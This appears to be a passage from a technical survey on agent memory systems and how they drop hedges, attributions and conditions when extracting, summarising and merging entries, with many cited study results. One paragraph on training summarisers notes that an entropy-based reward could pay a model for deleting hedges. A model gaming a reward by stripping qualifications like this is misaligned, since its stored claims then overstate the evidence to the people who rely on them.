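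Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested whether memory systems preserve another kind of qualification. They wrote dialogues for 40 invented users whose preferences depended on context, whose habits kept changing, or whose sources contradicted one another. An extraction counted as fully successful if its entries preserved the whole disagreement, including which context or source went with which claim. Letta did this in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. Letta did best here but worst in the tense test, so a system that keeps one kind of qualification well may still lose another. The two studies' set-ups differ too much to rank the products, but together they make it much more credible that extraction routinely drops qualifications. We still don't know how often "probably" disappears in ordinary use.

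### Four ways to record the doubt

The developer's remark of 12 May could go into memory in any of these forms:

| Form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original words | "someone said the test server probably moves on 1 June" |
| Hedge within the claim | According to an unnamed person, the test server will probably move on 1 June. |
| Separate label | The test server moves on 1 June. Source: unnamed person. Certainty: rumour. |
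| Number | The test server moves on 1 June. Confidence: 60. |

Kwon tested the second form in *Manufactured Confidence* by changing the extraction prompt. The default prompt called for "short standalone statements" that a later agent could rely on. The new one added an instruction to keep any hedge or attribution and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". An access-control agent then used the resulting entries to decide requests. For hedged hearsay, the rate at which it wrongly granted access fell from 0.45 to 0.10, and the rate at which it passed the decision on rose from 0.35 to 0.70. Extraction with the new prompt still captured all five facts. For confident statements from good sources, the agent made no wrong grants and passed nothing on, so the new prompt did not simply add doubt to everything.

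Some hedges were still lost under the new prompt, depending on the phrasing, and some wrong grants remained. The prompt also can't protect against a false claim that a user states confidently, because the message contains no doubt to preserve. The effect of such an instruction varies by model. When Panthi and colleagues asked models to preserve tense, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B stopped flattening verbs altogether, three others improved to varying degrees, and GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-2-32B got worse. A developer has to test the instruction on the model that will write the entries, and again after changing models.

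A separate label is easier to enforce, because software can reject an entry with an empty field. The format in *Explicit, Not Longer* has four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty (asserted, hedged, rumour or unverified) and the date when it held. In Kwon's tests, such fields survived later compression better than remarks in brackets. But a reader model may follow the confident sentence and ignore the label beside it. A coarse label can also be ambiguous. The extraction format of *MemGuard* (2026), a method for keeping contaminated entries out of memory, has a true-or-false field called "uncertain". In the test server entry, "true" could mean that the move is a rumour or that only its date is approximate.

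Displaying an empty field can also make a memory seem more certain than its source. Graphiti has a field for the date on which a fact stops being valid. When Panthi and colleagues displayed an empty one as "valid until: not set", all the reader models they tested judged the temporary facts more likely to still hold, even though nobody had said the facts would last.

A number is compact, and an agent can compare it directly with a threshold, such as the 0.8 for booking a deployment. But an extraction model that writes "60" bases it on one message, with no record of how often this colleague's rumours come true. *AI Memory Confidence Score* (Dutt, 2026), a guide for Mem0, warns against reading such a score as a probability unless somebody has calibrated it against real outcomes. A single number also leaves out the reason for the doubt.

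Storing the user's original words has the best experimental support. Panthi and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash store 120 facts twice, once as free text and once as a record with the user's words, a short normalised fact, the grammatical form and the date. The free text lost the temporary form (as in "I am working") in 99 of 120 cases, while every record kept the user's words. GLM-5.2 then received pairs of entries, one from "I work" and one from "I am working", and could either act on each entry or ask the user first. With free text, it acted on only the "work" entry in 23 pairs and only the "working" entry in 19, so the distinction was almost lost. With the records, it acted on only the "work" entry in 113 pairs and only the "working" entry in 18. Keeping the grammatical form without the user's words recovered only part of this difference.

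Quotations take up space and can be hard to understand outside their conversation, so it is best to store them with a rewritten claim. For the test server, a good entry would include the developer's sentence, a searchable version that keeps the doubt, and fields for the source and date. A numerical confidence score adds little until there are outcomes to check it against.

### What deployed products record

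Products commonly record a date, but it may be the wrong one for judging a claim. According to Mem0's release notes, entries in mem0 can carry the fields created_at and updated_at, which give the times when the software wrote and last changed an entry. An entry created today may repeat a rumour from March. The "timestamp" field described in AutoMem's *Memory Model* may hold either the time the memory was created or the time the event occurred, so an agent can't rely on it without a convention for which time it holds.

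Whether an entry records its source or certainty often depends on the developer's settings. Mem0's documentation describes custom prompts for extracting and updating facts, where a developer can add an instruction to preserve hedges. DataRobot's memory service uses mem0's default extraction prompt when the developer supplies no instructions, according to the company's *Agentic memory*. In Amazon's AgentCore, developers can list the metadata that a model should extract, such as a source or a certainty level. According to AWS, extraction fills in only the listed fields. Adding a field to the search index later does not fill it in for older entries, so it is better to choose these fields before the agent starts collecting memories.

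Some products have a field called "confidence", but its meaning differs between them. Cortex Memory's *Fact Integration in Memory API* includes an example prompt that has the extraction model give each fact a number from 0 to 100. In AutoMem, the number rates how confidently the software has classified the memory's type, so a rumour could score 0.95 because its type is very clear.

Ding and colleagues report that the typical agent log stores text without its source, time or level of trust. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) found that the memory systems they tested either didn't record whether entries had been replaced or withdrawn or had expired, or recorded it incorrectly.

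### A check to run at writing time

*FACTWASH* comes with a free program that compares an entry with its source before the agent saves it. For each sentence in the entry, the program finds the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, then uses word lists to look for a lost negation, condition, hedge, attribution or time. For the entry "The test server moves on 1 June", it would find that "someone said" and "probably" are in the developer's message but not in the entry. Two more checks cover arithmetic, such as whether a total still matches its figures. If no source sentence matches, the program reports the entry as uncheckable instead of passing it.

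Kwon measured how well the word lists detect such expressions on held-out text that other researchers had annotated. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that a list finds.

| Expression | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Condition | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedge | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 |

English has a limited number of explicit ways to say "not", but people keep inventing phrases to mark something as a rumour. Kwon added forty phrases to the lists, which raised recall from 25% to 92% on the test set the phrases came from. On a new set of unusual phrasings, recall was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%. The lists still missed "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is". The program has two chances to catch a remark that contains both a hedge and an attribution. If its misses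 were independent, it would overlook both with a probability of 0.34 × 0.51 ≈ 0.17, but they probably aren't, since someone who writes "scuttlebutt" is unlikely to add "reportedly".

The share of the program's flags that are false alarms depends on the material. About 73% of its flags were correct on the extracted memories Kwon used to tune it, but only 34% were correct on the Enron entries, where many lost attributions did no harm. The program also cannot detect an invented fact, or a change from access to "the test server" to access to "the server".

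Asking a language model whether an entry would mislead a reader is a poor substitute for Kwon's program. On 44 entries from real extraction runs, 20 of them bad, Claude Sonnet 5 found half of the bad ones and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 30%. The program found 95%, though its tuning helped. The models often approved an entry because the core fact had survived, as it does in factwashing. Haiku did better than the program on deliberately unusual phrasing, finding 92% of the bad entries against 58%. When Kwon instead asked Haiku whether a single sentence contained a hedge or an attribution, and required it to quote the words, recall was 17 points higher for hedges and 15 points higher for attributions than with the word lists. But when these answers were used to add flags to real entries, all three added flags were wrong, so Kwon's program uses the model only to withdraw flags.

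A practical check can combine these results:

1. Save the message with its speaker and date before a model rewrites it.
2. Compare the entry with the message, using the word lists. Record an entry as unchecked if no sentence matches.
3. If a hedge, attribution or other qualification is missing, add the speaker's own sentence to the entry. A false alarm then costs only a little space. Asking the model to repair its wording is less promising: in a pilot with ten sessions in *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon found that repairs to eight notes changed no final decision, because later compression removed the restored words.
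4. Have a person read a sample of the entries that passed, with extra ones from conversations full of hearsay.

Before deployment, and after every change of model or prompt, the developer should also run extraction on matched pairs of messages, such as the rumour about the test server and a message in which operations confirms the date. If both messages produce the same entry, with no quotation or label to tell them apart, the developer should change the prompt or the model.

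## Summarising and merging memories

An agent may write "probably" in a memory entry, but a model can drop the word a month later, when the memory has grown and the model has to shorten it to fit a length limit. This consolidation step often starts from an earlier summary instead of the original messages, so whatever one rewrite loses is missing from all the later ones.

### Why qualifiers go first

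Suppose a model has to shorten "someone said the test server probably moves on 1 June". Deleting "someone said" and "probably" saves three of the ten words, and the rest still answers the question "When does the server move?" Deleting "on 1 June" also saves three words, but removes the answer. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon notes that developers tune memory systems for token count, speed and retrieval quality. All three goals reward cutting words that don't carry the answer, and none penalises cutting words that show how well supported a claim was.

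English makes this easy because its markers of hearsay are optional. In many other languages, a speaker has to indicate grammatically whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from somebody else. Kwon's four-field record puts a similar obligation on memory entries:

| Field | Entry for the test server |
|---|---|
| CLAIM | The test server moves on 1 June |
| SOURCE | unnamed person, reported by a developer |
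| CERTAINTY | rumor |
| AS_OF | 12 May |

### The same standing in a field or in brackets

To test the format, Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects such as office projects, medicine, news and schedules, each in two versions. One version gave the source and certainty on labelled lines, as in the record above but without the date. The other put the same words in brackets after the claim, as in "The test server moves on 1 June (per an unnamed person; rumor)". A model then compressed each version, along with seven routine notes such as meeting times, into at most 25 words or at most 12. The prompt, settings, other notes and their order were the same for both versions. Three repeats at each limit gave 360 pairs per model.

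A separate model call, used as a blind reader, received only the compressed memory and the claim to look up. It judged whether the memory presented the claim as established fact, presented it as qualified, or did not contain it.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing kept with labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Standing kept with brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
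| Difference, in points | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| 95% interval | 10.8 to 20.6 | 8.9 to 21.9 | 11.4 to 20.0 |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The last column reports a pre-registered repeat. An earlier run with ten claims, all about office work, had found a difference of 3.7 points on each model, too small to distinguish from zero. Kwon wrote the other fifty claims after seeing that result, so could have favoured wordings that suited the labelled format. For the repeat, Kwon wrote sixty new claims and published them before the run, along with a prediction of 8 to 25 points and a rule for what would count as failure.

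The results at 25 words on Haiku support the idea that qualifiers are lost first. Of the claims with brackets, 52% disappeared, 28% became bare facts and 21% kept their standing, so more than half of the surviving claims had lost it. With labelled fields, 45% disappeared, 11% became bare facts and 44% kept their standing. At 12 words, or one and a half words per note, even labelled fields preserved standing in only about one case in six. At looser limits, the difference between the formats was small.

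### Labels help, extra length does not

A labelled record is 12 characters longer than the bracketed version, so Kwon also tested whether length explained the gain. One of the six forms was a padded note, which kept the brackets and added "Filed with the rest." It was the longest form but did no better than the short bracketed note.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5, points | Sonnet 4.5, points |
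|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence of padding | +0.8 | −10.3 |
| Take the standing out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Then state it in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Add labels to separate, unlabelled lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |

The blind reader found a loss from padding on Sonnet, but the word-list program from *FACTWASH* measured a gain of 5.8 points, so Kwon does not conclude that padding does harm. Under the blind reader, labels helped on both models, but the value of full sentences depended on the model. The program could not confirm the gain from labels because its word lists do not cover labels such as "CERTAINTY: rumor".

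Full sentences ("This came from an unnamed person. It is a rumor.") preserved the standing about as well as labelled fields, although the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good. Fields are easier to check because software doesn't have to recognise every way of expressing doubt in the memory. Kwon's checker applies three rules: if the source contains a hedge, CERTAINTY may not be "asserted"; if it names a speaker, SOURCE may not be empty; and if it gives a date, AS_OF may not be empty. The checker still needs word lists to find the hedge in the original message, so it will pass "CERTAINTY: asserted" on a rumour whose wording isn't covered by the lists.

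The format works worst when sources disagree. One of Kwon's claims was that the Helsinki office owned a customer relationship, with the source "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin". A single SOURCE field has to compress both statements into one phrase, much like the brackets it was meant to replace. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst had conflicting sources, and across all seven such claims the format brought almost no gain on Sonnet. Allowing several sources per record is the obvious fix, but Kwon has not tested it.

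In these runs, each model was both the compressor and the blind reader. The word-list program measured the same difference on Haiku and about twice as large a difference on Sonnet, and Kwon's own labels for 50 memories matched the reader's in 86% of cases. These results are good evidence that the format helps these two models under severe limits. However, both models come from one company and one person wrote all the claims, so a developer should repeat the comparison on the model that will do the summarising.

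### When a summary is worse than an empty memory

If a memory preserves a hedge, the agent can see that the claim may be wrong, but it also needs enough information to use a later correction. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with small problems such as the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. Kwon planted the false premise that the pens came to $27, which led the model to a total of $55, and then compressed the conversation into a note of fixed length. In a later session, a correction identified where the mistake was without giving the answer.

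| What the note keeps | What a correction about the pens allows |
|---|---|
| "The pens come to $27", "the total is $55" | Nothing, because the number and price of the pens are gone |
| "7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2" | 9 × 2 = 18, and 28 + 18 = 46 |
| Nothing | Nothing, but there is no wrong total to repeat |

With the first kind of note, four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong value, although they declined to answer when the memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases. But when Kwon gave them a required output field and no option to abstain, they entered the inherited wrong value 72% to 100% of the time, and never did so with an empty memory. Deployed agents often face this situation, because many tool calls have required fields.

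A stronger model helped most when part of the source remained, and the gap between weak and strong models then reached 46 points. It did not help when the source was gone, as the data-processing inequality predicts, or when the whole source survived, because any model could then do the sum easily. Padding the summary with neutral text to match the length of the source note did not help.

The remedy is to instruct the model writing the notes to keep the source and drop any conclusion that a reader can work out again. Corrections succeeded in 49% to 88% of cases when a weak model wrote the notes, and in all cases when a frontier model did. The method fails when the source is too long for the note, and the agent may then calculate from an incomplete list without detecting that items are missing. Kwon's safeguard is to check, when the note is written, whether it contains enough to recompute the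 answer. Corrections succeeded with 93% of the notes that passed this check and with none that failed it.

The paper's subtitle, "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", is too broad. Every stored conclusion in these tests was wrong by design, and a store of conclusions that are mostly right can be well worth having. In the deployment example, acting on a bare date is worthwhile as long as more than 80% of such dates are right. The experiment does show the harm that the remaining errors can do. Suppose somebody later explains that the colleague had confused the test server with the staging server. An agent that kept the developer's message can see that this removes the only evidence for 1 June, but one that kept only "book the tests for 2 June" may not connect the correction with its plan.

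### Repeated rewriting

Errors can spread when an agent builds new memories from old ones. In Kwon's tests of such loops, a single error whose source was gone affected more and more later steps, and only corrections that supplied the right answer repaired them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that turn records of past tasks into written lessons and keep revising them. The rewriting loop is much the same, but the lessons are about how to do something rather than facts about servers, and the researchers measured task success rather than hedges.

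Their clearest test used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 solved all of them without memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions, updating the memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results show it as the share solved.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. The correct solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop in accuracy came from updating the memory one puzzle at a time.

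A larger test covered 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. The model's average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Selecting puzzles the model had already solved inflates the accuracy without memory, but does not bias the comparison between one pass and ten.

Newer models with more control over their memories also got worse. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own lessons over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, at 22%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting level, rising from 40% to a peak of 58% before falling to 48%.

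The researchers found three mechanisms behind the decline:

- **Wrong grouping.** When the model had to consolidate at every step, it often combined records from different types of problem into one lesson. When it could keep records unchanged, it eventually sorted all six types correctly, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples.
- **Lost conditions.** Rewriting removed the circumstances in which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first.
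- **Overfitting.** When the examples were too similar, the lessons worked on exact repeats of the same puzzles but failed on simple variations.

Of the changes that can occur when a memory is rewritten, losing a condition most resembles losing "probably". In both cases the new sentence is shorter and looks more widely useful, but it claims more than the evidence supports. In one sequence of 15 science tasks, overgeneralised lessons built up about five times as fast in a memory that combined all the tasks as in memories written separately for each task, according to a model that classified the entries.

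Zhang and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do during an update, to find out which part of the process was responsible:

| Update method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

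The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but its table doesn't clearly support this. Making the memory add-only gained 6.8 points, and hiding earlier lessons from the model while it wrote new ones gained another 20. The greater danger may be that the model reads its old mistakes as it writes new lessons. For a memory of facts, the equivalent fix would be to write each new summary from the original messages instead of the last summary.

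Keeping only raw records is a useful baseline but not a permanent solution, because the records grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the records as evidence and writing lessons selectively, instead of after every task.

### Summaries with links to the source

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that keeps both summaries and the full conversation. It stores the conversation as unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and links every summary to the pages it came from. For each question, the system first retrieves summaries, and a small model called a router decides whether they contain enough evidence. If they don't, the system reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the conversation.

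Zhu and colleagues trained the router on questions for which they had two answers, one from the summaries and one from the log. The router learned to open the log when the summary answer was vague or wrong and the log supplied what was missing. Further training rewarded correct answers and penalised unnecessary reading. On LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations, the results were:

| Memory used | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
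|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, with the log when needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Log always | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

The paper reports a 54.1% saving in input tokens compared with always reading the log, but this excludes the 584 tokens the router reads for each question. Including them reduces the saving to 46%. On LongMemEval, the combined system scored 75.2%, compared with 67.8% for summaries and 80.8% for the log.

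The links made a modest difference. On questions where the summaries fell short, accuracy was 81.7% with links and 77.5% without them, when the system had to search the entire log. The router is the weaker part, since it identified only 71.7% of the questions that needed the log. A missing hedge is probably even harder for it to detect. If a summary mentions a book recommendation but not the title, the router can detect the gap when a user asks for the title. But "The test server moves on 1 June" looks like a complete answer to "When does the server move?", even if the source included "probably". The agent will find that word only if something else makes it follow the link, such as a rule that it must read the source before booking anything.

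Links are also useful when the evidence for a conclusion changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that record the reasons for each verdict, so they can recheck it when one of those reasons fails. In the main setting, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls, but it depends on the agent having recorded the right reasons. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) likewise lets the agent revise its conclusions during consolidation, but not the recorded history. In one case, the agent used stored images to correct an interpretation that it could not have corrected from its written description alone.

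A later reader needs more than a link to the source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can keep track of their evidence, also lists the period for which an entry is valid, any conflict with other entries and the later decisions it influenced. A record of those decisions would show that the plan the agent wrote on 28 May depends on the rumour of 12 May.

### Checking a merge before accepting it

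A model can also propose a merge while the original entries stay in use until the proposal passes a check. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) accepts a merged entry only if it meets three conditions. A judge model must find nothing important missing on at least two of three prompts, the entry must score at least 0.45 on a measure of how much source content it covers, and it must be no more than 90% as long as the originals. The judge is prompted to check whether the facts survive, whether the entry can still be used to answer future questions, and whether the merge has omitted or contradicted anything. If one of the originals has often helped to answer questions, all three verdicts must be favourable.

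The researchers compared 100 checked merges with 100 unchecked ones on LoCoMo, and used models from a different family to look for lost facts. They found losses in 18 of the unchecked merges and none of the checked ones. With 100 cases, the true rate of loss for checked merges could still be almost 3%. Of 1,120 test questions that could be answered from the memory before merging, 24 could no longer be answered after the unchecked merges and 3 after the checked ones.

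Merging with the safety check reduced the active store by only 1.42%, compared with 1.55% without it. The reduction was small mostly because the conversations contained few real duplicates, rather than because of the check. A more aggressive method that also deleted entries reduced the store by 7.15%, but an audit found that it lost information in 385 of 615 operations. MEMOIR also archives the originals, so total storage doesn't shrink.

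*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a harder problem for any such check. A merge can combine individually plausible facts into a statement that nobody made, such as the line on "the June server", which was merged from notes about two servers. When the evidence is scattered across several messages, a checking model may find support for each part and accept the whole. The paper calls this the distributed-evidence paradox.

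Looking at more of the history produced support for nearly 60% of the memories whose cited passages had not been enough. But different checking models rejected different unsupported entries, and more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid ones. For uncertain claims, a developer can add a stricter rule that merges only entries with the same certainty and keeps all their source links. This rule needs no judgement by a model. If the agent merged its note of 12 May with the plan based on it, both links would lead back to a single message from a developer.

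### Training the summariser

A team can also retrain the model that writes the summaries. Developers usually train such models by rewarding correct final answers, which gives little indication of which of many summaries lost the important information. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also score each intermediate summary. After every update, they ask the model what progress it has made and what information it still needs, with only the current summary to go on. They then measure the average uncertainty of the model's word choices as it answers, which they call belief entropy. An agent with a clear summary should give a more predictable answer, so its entropy should be lower. The reward after update *k* is

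Rₖ = α σ(−Hₖ) + r

where Hₖ is the belief entropy, *r* is the score for the final answer, α sets the weight of the entropy term, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An entropy of 0.2 contributes 0.45α and an entropy of 1.5 contributes 0.18α, so the model earns more for summaries that leave it less uncertain.

On documents of 224,000 to 3.5 million tokens, the method was about 3 points more accurate on average than the same memory design trained only on final answers. The gain was similar for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Runs in which entropy fell more tended to end with better answers.

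However, this reward can favour removing hedges from uncertain claims, because entropy measures how sure the model is, not whether it is right. Deleting "probably" from the server entry could easily make the model's answer more predictable and so raise the reward. The deletion would lower the final score only if the training tasks included rumours that turned out to be false. The researchers also tried asking the model for its final answer after each summary, instead of asking about progress and gaps. That version did worse than training on final answers alone, and they suggest that it encouraged the model to become confident before it had enough evidence. Asking what is still missing reduces this risk, but they did not test whether the summaries kept hedges.

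### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Added cost | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 12 characters per note compared with brackets, no extra model calls | At writing |
| Links and a full log | Storage for the whole history, and about 15 times the input tokens of summaries alone | At every question |
| Checked merging | About 1,500 tokens and 2.9 seconds for a typical run, plus an archive of the originals | In the background, every eight questions |
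| Scoring summaries in training | Access to the model's weights, several full runs per training task and an extra answer after each update | Before deployment |

TierMem can use fewer tokens over time because it writes what it finds in the log back into the summaries. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the same questions three times, average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5%. Real users repeat themselves less exactly, so the reduction in tokens would be smaller.

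For an agent that stores claims like the one about the test server, labelled fields and a link to the original message add little enough overhead to use everywhere. Merging is harder to justify because it saves just 1.42%. It is usually simpler to keep the entries separate and shorten only the copy that goes into the context window, making that copy from the stored records each time. A team that trains its own summariser should include training examples where a hedged claim later proved false, so that dropping the hedge lowers the final score.

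## Storing several possible conclusions with probabilities

An agent calls a tool and the call times out. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the tool was broken, that a broken tool times out 99% of the time, and that a working one does so 5% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the chance of a timeout under that explanation, then divides by the total:

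Pr(broken | timeout) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.099 / 0.144 ≈ 0.69

If an agent writes "the tool is broken" in its memory when there is a 31% chance that the tool works, it loses the record of that chance. The agent may also stop calling the tool, and then it will never see the successful call that would correct the entry.

An agent that stores the 0.69 can keep updating it. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observation if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. A timeout has a ratio of 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, so it raises the odds that the tool is broken from 1/9 to 2.2. A second timeout raises them to 43.6, a probability of 0.98. If the second call succeeds instead, the ratio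 is 0.01/0.95 and the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.02. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, given the state of the tool, one timeout does not make another more likely. Two calls during the same ten-second network failure break this assumption, and the second timeout should then multiply the odds by much less than 19.8.

### How BeliefMem updates an entry

BeliefMem, the system that Liao and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps rival conclusions in memory with a number for each. It works in five steps:

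1. A model reads a session and returns 14 to 20 memory objects. Each has a subject, a predicate, a conclusion, references to the dialogue and a number called "prob". The subject and predicate help to define an attribute, such as the date of the test server's move, and the conclusion is a candidate value for it.
2. If the candidate is new, the system adds it with the extracted number, but raises anything below 0.7 to 0.7 and lowers anything above 0.9 to 0.9.
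3. If the candidate is already in memory with a value *p*, the system merges the new evidence. With the extracted number as the evidence strength Δ, the new value is min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99).
4. If the new evidence supports a different value for the same attribute, the old candidate drops to 0.25. The system archives its earlier value for questions about the past.
5. For each query, the system ranks entries by similarity and recency, and gives the reader model up to four candidates per attribute with their numbers.

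The formula in step 3 is a noisy-OR. It treats the old belief and the new evidence as two independent reasons for the claim, so the claim fails only if both reasons fail. The cap stops any entry from reaching certainty.

The candidates' numbers don't have to add up to one. Liao and colleagues chose this because the list of possible conclusions is open-ended, and they did not want the number for a well-supported conclusion to depend on how many rivals it has. The extraction prompt contains an instruction to extract facts that the session supports, but none to generate rival explanations. In the timeout example, "the tool is temporarily overloaded" would enter the memory only if the model generated it without being instructed to, or if it came up in a later session.

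### How well it performed

On LoCoMo, Liao and colleagues used an F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Mem0, score published by its developers | 41.0 | – |
| Mem0, rerun by Liao and colleagues | 35.2 | 39.7 |

With GPT-4o mini, BeliefMem scores 7.2 points higher than the rerun of Mem0, but only 1.4 points higher than Mem0's published score. The smaller figure is safer to quote because a competitor's rerun may not use the best settings. With GPT-4o, Mem0 did slightly better on questions that combine information from several sessions, although keeping alternatives should help with such questions.

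ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. Using a memory built from expert runs on training tasks, the agent completed 59.9% of the test tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with ReadAgent, the best of the other systems, and 39.8% with Mem0. Without memory, it completed 22.4%. The BeliefMem result comes from a memory of 1,500 expert runs, the best of six sizes that the researchers tried on the test tasks. The figure was 52.5% with 1,000 runs and 53.3% with 2,000. With all 3,000, the number the other systems had, BeliefMem completed 58.7%, though ReadAgent did slightly better in unfamiliar rooms. The test had 274 tasks, so this overall lead of under five points over ReadAgent could be chance, but the lead over Mem0 is too large to be chance.

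To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | LoCoMo, F1 | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| All conclusions kept, numbers hidden from the reader | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Only the most likely conclusion kept | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| No merging of new evidence | 20.4 | 40.8% |
| No adding of new entries | 14.5 | 22.6% |

On ALFWorld, keeping the alternatives adds 23 points, and showing their probabilities adds another 8. An agent looking for a mug apparently gains most from knowing the other places where it might be. On LoCoMo, the probabilities seem to matter more. However, the version that kept one conclusion scored far below Mem0, which also keeps a single conclusion for each fact, so dropping the alternatives must have damaged something besides the record of uncertainty. This is probably because many attributes have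 several true values. If somebody has painted a sunset, a horse and a lake, all three are correct answers, so a memory that keeps only the most likely painting gets the answer wrong.

The correction test began with 102 wrong conclusions in the ALFWorld memory, each ranked so high that the right one was not retrieved. Over ten updates, the memory received a random mixture of valid and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a memory that stored a single conclusion, after 4.75 updates on average. The test measured how the entries ranked, not whether the agent then acted correctly.

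*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two versions of an agent. Both had the same record of everything the agent had seen, but one also had a belief about where unseen objects might be. That version did consistently better on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks. Both benchmarks suit the method because there are only a few possible locations, and the agent can confirm or rule one out by opening a cupboard.

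### Checking the arithmetic

BeliefMem's rules give strange results for the test server. Suppose the extraction model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the rumour of 12 May, 0.9 to the later message from operations, and 0.7 to every other later mention.

| What the agent reads | 1 June | 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour of 1 June | 0.70 | – |
| Its own plan, based on the rumour | 0.91 | – |
| A summary that repeats the plan | 0.97 | – |
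| Operations: the move is on 8 June | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Somebody repeats the rumour | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The value in the first row is too high because no candidate can enter below 0.7. A rumour to which the model gives a probability of only 0.2 would also enter at 0.7. The texts in the next two rows both derive from the rumour, so they add no evidence, but the noisy-OR counts them as new evidence. Three copies of one remark of strength 0.7 give 1 − 0.3³ = 0.97, and a fourth reaches the cap.

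More generally, the noisy-OR can't lower a value. Under Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true leaves the probability unchanged, and one that is more likely if the claim is false lowers it. In BeliefMem, any support above zero raises the value, and only a challenge lowers it, to 0.25. It drops to 0.25 however well supported the claim was, and whether the challenge came from the operations team or from gossip.

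In the last row, the rumour again has a higher probability than the official date. If the software follows the published rules and each observation supports one value, the value mentioned last will always have the highest probability, because the observation lowers every rival to 0.25 and leaves its own value above that. A store that overwrites old entries would also return the latest value, but with BeliefMem the reader can still see the other date. The rules also conflict in the paper's own example, in which repeated timeouts support both "the API failed" and "the API is rate-limited". The merging rule would raise both probabilities, while the rule on contradictions would lower both.

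Liao and colleagues report that the true conclusion ended with the highest stored value in 87.7% of 211 LoCoMo answers. This result measures only ranking, which can be right even if every value is wrong. They acknowledge that the values are "not calibrated probabilities" and use them for ranking and updating. The extraction prompt does not define "prob", so the model may be rating the truth of the claim, the strength of the evidence or its own accuracy in reading the conversation. A developer should therefore not compare a BeliefMem value with a threshold such as the 0.8 for booking a deployment.

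### Counting each source once

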